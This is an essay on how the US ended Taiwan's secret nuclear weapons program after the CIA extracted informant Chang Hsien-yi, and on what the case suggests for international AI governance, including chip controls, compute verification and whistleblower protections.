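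The public learned of the affair in March. Two opposition legislators asked the government about Chang on 8 March, and the defence minister disclosed a warrant for his arrest. Officials said they did not know where he was. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) cited Taipei newspaper reports that he might have taken confidential blueprints to America. (Chang told the BBC that he took no documents.) Ten days later the Los Angeles Times relayed a *New York Times* report that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant able to produce plutonium.

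This halt lasted mainly because the equipment was gone. To start again, Taiwan would have needed another suitable reactor, more heavy water and a new separation plant, all of which would have been hard to hide from a government that now knew where to look. Taiwan also banned nuclear research in military programs and secret military research in nuclear ones, ending the arrangement between INER and the Chungshan Institute that had been the program's cover. Weber adds that democracy and an independent press made a secret program harder to run. Taiwan still feared China, and Albright and Stricker stress that it gave up the program while that conflict was unresolved.

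The failed halt of the 1970s also helped, because it had started the removal of the used fuel and kept American experts in regular contact with INER's scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in 1997 that these constraints "proved essential" when Taiwan tried again to separate plutonium.

### How much Chang's evidence mattered

Albright calls Chang the most crucial of the informants who helped Washington end the program. He told Cheung that the Americans had been playing "cat-and-mouse" with Taiwan for years, and that Chang gave them evidence Taiwan "couldn't deny". The National Security Archive also credits the CIA's removal of Chang with forcing Taiwan to move its research away from weapons.

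Tung finds this hard to believe. American inspectors had never stopped visiting INER. In about two years INER had placed many foreign orders for the weapons project, and the State Department had checked the intended uses and accepted INER's explanations. The new hot laboratory stood in plain view in an outer compound of the Chungshan Institute. In the past the Americans had sent inspectors to INER over much slighter clues. Tung asks why they waited if INER's deputy director was really a long-standing spy. He also asks why they gave him up when they could have sent another inspection team and left him in his post.

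Tung accepts that the CIA had recruited Chang at some point. He suggests that the agency asked for Chang's help again during the October 1987 trip, perhaps without telling him the real reason, and that Chang may have agreed partly to ruin Chou, whom he resented. The China Times, which serialised the book, headlined the next two instalments with Tung's larger claim that Washington was manufacturing a nuclear crisis to make Chiang Ching-kuo replace Hau, and that Chiang's sudden death upset the plan.

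The delay has fairly ordinary explanations. Taiwan had been explaining away shielded laboratories for fifteen years and could have called this one civilian too, but that would have become harder as construction progressed. Acting on Chang's reports would also have put him at risk. Farley writes that American officials thought his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him, and that a prosecution would have embarrassed both governments. Tung objects that Taiwan's security services showed no sign of suspecting him. But if the danger lay in using his evidence, the CIA had to get him out before Dean confronted Lee, whether or not anyone suspected him yet.

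Tung's theory about Hau partly agrees with the standard account, since Albright and Stricker also think that fear of Hau determined the timing. Tung disagrees with them about whether the nuclear danger was Washington's reason for acting or its pretext. He accepts that the new hot laboratory existed, so the crisis was probably not entirely manufactured, though American officials may well have wanted to weaken Hau too.

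Chang describes his role more modestly than Albright does. He told the BBC that "the American government had all the evidence" and needed him to corroborate it, but Weber credits him with revealing the new facility. Both accounts could be right, because some of the evidence the Americans had by January 1988 presumably came from Chang's earlier reports. The CIA may also have had other sources, so it is hard to say whether the program would have survived without him, but he at least made it much harder to deny.

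Nearly everyone who has told this story has a stake in it. Albright and Stricker relied heavily on Chang, call him a patriot and want Taiwan's government to recognise his heroism. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave their book two stars out of five and wrote that it leaves "a great deal to be desired". Chang and Hau have reputations to defend, and Ho became an anti-nuclear activist. Tung argues mostly from what he thinks a sensible spy agency would have done, and his claim that Chang was safe depends on security services that had failed to notice him for years. American records could settle some of this, but the titles of several State Department papers on the National Archives list were still secret in 2014. The dismantlement is much better documented than the reasons for its timing.

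### Hero or traitor

Chang says that he acted to prevent a war. He took seriously the warning of China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Beijing would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and he did not want Chinese people on either side of the strait to kill each other. At the launch of his book, he said he also feared "ambitious politicians", the Taipei Times reported. He has claimed that Chiang Kai-shek's widow and a group of generals loyal to her set up a separate chain of command to speed up the weapons work, but this seems to rest on his word. He also told the BBC that the most important reason he agreed was the CIA's effort to assure him of his safety, which is easier to believe because it does not make him look heroic.

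Some critics reject Chang's explanation, and others think it irrelevant. The Taipei Times commentary accuses him of rationalising his defection and compares him to Justin Lin, an army captain who swam to China in 1979. Wang Ting-yu, a senior legislator of the Democratic Progressive Party, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven", whatever one's politics. His party officially opposes nuclear weapons, so he objects to the betrayal though he agrees with its result. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, also calls Chang a traitor, and thinks the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing.

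Su Tzu-yun, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks that losing the program has not greatly weakened the island's defences. He told Cheung that the government of the 1980s imagined using small nuclear weapons against a landing force, and that precision missiles can now do that job. Albright agrees with the 1972 intelligence estimate that a bomb could have provoked China and caused Taiwan to lose American support. Huang's argument has probably become somewhat stronger as China's military has grown. But Taiwan would have had to survive the years between revealing a weapon and having enough of them to deter an attack.

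Some Taiwanese critics also say Chang had no right to decide by himself that the island was better off without a nuclear deterrent. The objection is serious, although the public had no say in the decision to build a deterrent either. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and its government denied that the program existed.

The warrant for Chang's arrest expired in July 2000. He settled in Idaho, worked at a US government nuclear laboratory until he retired in 2013, and has never gone back to Taiwan.

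## What the case can teach about governing AI

People who write about governing AI often draw lessons from nuclear history, but they seldom seem to look at Taiwan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works of this kind. Recurring precedents include physicists' early attempts at secrecy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, explained how the superpowers held back their allies in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, but did not mention Taiwan. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. The count omits Taiwan, perhaps because most governments do not recognise it as a state.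 Robichaud and Baker both argue for mechanisms that Taiwan's history illustrates, but neither uses it as evidence.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a precedent can be instructive even where it doesn't fit, because it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a sensible way to use Taiwan's case, which can show what the policy depended on even though one country's history can't show that a policy works in general.

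### What restraining an ally depends on

A protector can restrain an ally only if the ally depends on it and needs something it controls. The protector must also be willing to carry out its threats and able to detect cheating.

Robichaud writes in Asterisk that after India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States repeated its promises to defend allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc. He calls these arrangements "transactional". Protection made a bomb less useful, and export controls and the threat of sanctions made it harder and riskier to pursue. Taiwan got only half of this bargain, because Washington increased the pressure on the program while withdrawing its troops, its recognition and finally the defence treaty. A bomb became riskier to pursue but also more attractive, so it is not surprising that the first halt didn't last.

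The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka found in *Atomic Assurance* (2018) that keeping an ally from starting a nuclear program is easier than stopping one already under way. He also found that the ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States helped most in stopping one. Taiwan fits both findings. American officials blocked the West German reprocessing plant in three months but needed another fifteen years to end the program, which they did in large part by threatening the island's nuclear power industry. For AI, this suggests that a protector should act before its allies have trained staff and large data centres of their own.

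### Chips in place of plutonium

Washington never controlled the material for a Taiwanese bomb, which came from the Canadian-supplied TRR. It could withhold arms and power-station fuel, and it used that leverage to make Taiwan give up the weapons program. With AI, advanced chips would be both the leverage and the material. A country needs them for ordinary AI services and could also use them to train a dangerous model, so a supplier that stopped selling them would hurt the economy and the AI program at once.

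Many people doubt that AI has an equivalent of plutonium, and Baker explains why nuclear materials are unusually easy to track. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step towards a bomb, and both materials are fairly rare and give off radiation. Enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. AI leaves no such traces, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

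Researchers on compute governance, which means controlling AI through the computing power it needs, reply that chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, which comes from many more places. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes a machine essential to producing them.

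Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any with at least 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or the equivalent. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Their draft would still require monitoring of any group of more than 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10^24 calculations, the limit above which the draft bans training.

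A dangerous AI project could become harder to detect over time because it would need fewer chips. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, depends on physics and stays roughly constant. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough, though critics think the true figure could be two to eight times smaller. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would then need about 1,200 in four years, few enough that intelligence agencies might miss them. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police than chips.

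Chips can also be moved across borders. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update August 25 2026* (2026), Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people for smuggling servers with Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export rules. The defendants allegedly claimed that 130 servers were for a rented facility in Taiwan, which lacked the rack space, power and bandwidth to use them. The alleged order was too large for its stated purpose, as INER's fuel plant had been. The case is also an example of Taiwan enforcing the rules of its protector, the United States, and three of the accused worked for the American companies Nvidia and Super Micro.

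A chip embargo would be a slower threat than a fuel embargo, because most power reactors refuel every year or two, while chips keep working for a few years after the last delivery. Taiwan still relies on the United States for its defence, but it now has bargaining power that Chiang Ching-kuo lacked, because American AI companies rely on it for most of their advanced chips.

### Rivals, and a protector in the race

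The biggest gap in the analogy is China, which does not depend on American protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without making anyone else stop, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their plan therefore starts with an agreement between the United States and China, which would then work together to bring in other countries or hold them back. The kind of pressure the United States put on Taiwan could help only with those other countries.

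The United States restrained Taiwan, its ally, partly as a service to Beijing, its rival. An agreement with China on AI might give an American government a similar motive to restrain Taiwan, Japan or Britain. Without one, it has much less reason to restrain its allies. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see the benefits of restraint in the same way.

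The United States is also a leading competitor in AI. Its demands could still succeed, since it had thousands of nuclear weapons when it told Taiwan to have none, and Taiwan gave in. But it had nothing to gain from a Taiwanese bomb, whereas it could gain a good deal from an ally's AI through chip sales, shared research and military use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want to keep dangerous AI from such actors and deter rival states from seeking dominance, but a friendly democracy with its own AI program is neither a rogue actor nor a rival.

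Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz also describes, is closer to the bargain with Taiwan. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Countries would get supplies in return for restraint, as Taiwan did, but the United States would also have to regulate its own AI.

A threat also needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden work. In 2023 Robichaud saw no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe. The dispute over Taiwan's laser work involved the same problem on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues propose a permanent office to interpret the limits on AI research and change them as the field develops. Such an office would have helped in Taiwan, though it would also give governments a permanent forum for arguing about the limits.

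### What inspectors miss

Inspectors are better at checking what a country declares than at finding what it hides. Baker reports that under the standard agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq's secret program used buildings next to declared ones, much as INER shared a site with the Chungshan Institute. In the 1990s the agency introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which covers other buildings on a nuclear site. This would have helped in Taiwan, where inspectors worked under still older agreements.

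Even then, somebody usually has to tell the inspectors where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. (Taiwan is a partial exception, since an inspector probably found the uncovered exit port in the TRR's fuel pond.)

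Programs that stayed secret are missing from any such list. Baker thinks there are few of them, partly because a government that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige wants others to know. Taiwan wanted only the option of building a bomb, which it had good reason to keep secret, so its history makes Baker's conclusion somewhat less certain.

Baker later co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. All three need substantial development before governments could trust them. The others are national intelligence gathering, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Governments could use these fairly soon, but nobody knows how reliable they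 would be against a state determined to cheat.

### Whistleblowers and informants

The CIA recruited Chang Hsien-yi as an informant, told him what to find out and decided how to use the results. He believed in what he was doing, but he was working for an intelligence service, whereas a whistleblower reports wrongdoing on his own initiative. An article about Chang carried by ABC 17 News nevertheless calls what he did whistle-blowing and compares him with Mordechai Vanunu, who decided for himself to expose Israel's nuclear program and chose to do so through a British newspaper in 1986.

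A whistleblower program works best when the government or company under scrutiny cooperates by letting its staff talk to outsiders and promising not to punish them. An intelligence service can recruit an informant without anyone's permission, so informants are more useful against a government that wouldn't cooperate. But Baker and colleagues note that espionage is more adversarial and that other countries cannot easily check the information it produces.

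The draft by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the coalition or one of its member governments. A scientist who reported secretly to the CIA would apparently qualify. Members would have to offer such people and their families asylum, safe-conduct papers and secure transit, and could not prosecute them. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include two laws for defectors. One, from 1949, let the CIA bring in up to 100 a year with their immediate families, and the other, from 1992, offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

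This is close to what the CIA did for Chang, except that Taiwan never agreed to it and issued a warrant for his arrest. The draft would have made that warrant a violation. A government that signed would be promising to tolerate what some Taiwanese still call treason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty at least for financial rewards, which they concede might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

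### What a disclosure needs

Chang was a valuable informant because, as deputy director, he could see much of the program, while most of INER's staff knew far less. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders or suppliers might also notice a hidden data centre. A careful government could still divide up the work so that few people understood the whole project. Baker and colleagues therefore propose showing employees the official declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who knows nothing about a violation may still notice that a declaration is wrong.

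This safeguard is weakening as AI models take over more research from people. Baker and colleagues suggest training the models to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would then know about the violation and could report it.

An insider's word is rarely enough without a way to check it. In Taiwan, American officials could inspect the hot cells. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. However, the council running the agreement would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. The evidence might also be easier to destroy than it was in Taiwan, because a company could delete many files in a day, which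 would have been too little time to move a half-built separation plant.

Informants also need to be safe. Baker and colleagues propose a legal equivalent of the CIA's safehouses for employees whose phones and computers may be under surveillance. Employers would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, and every visit could last the same amount of time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Companies with 100,000 employees could hardly send everyone, so the visits would mainly cover the people most likely to know about violations. Existing law offers informants less protection. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from his own government. The European Union's AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but this would probably help more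 against a company than against a secret state program.

Fear of the technology might also persuade some insiders to talk. Scher and colleagues think people in a secret superintelligence project may be worried about what they are building. But their convictions may not be enough unless they are also protected, since even Chang gave the most weight to the CIA's assurances about his safety.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the information. Chang told the intelligence service of the one government that could cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel and arms, and Taiwan's program was over within months of his departure. Vanunu revealed Israel's program publicly and spent 18 years in prison, but Israel kept its weapons. The cases also differ in timing, since Israel had had the bomb for nearly twenty years when Vanunu spoke, while Taiwan had not yet built one.

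An insider in a dependent ally's secret AI program could hope for a similar result, but an insider at an American company could not, because the United States has no protector to restrain it. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the technical body would pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. An American engineer who reported to it would in effect be informing China about an American program, and many Americans would probably call that spying.
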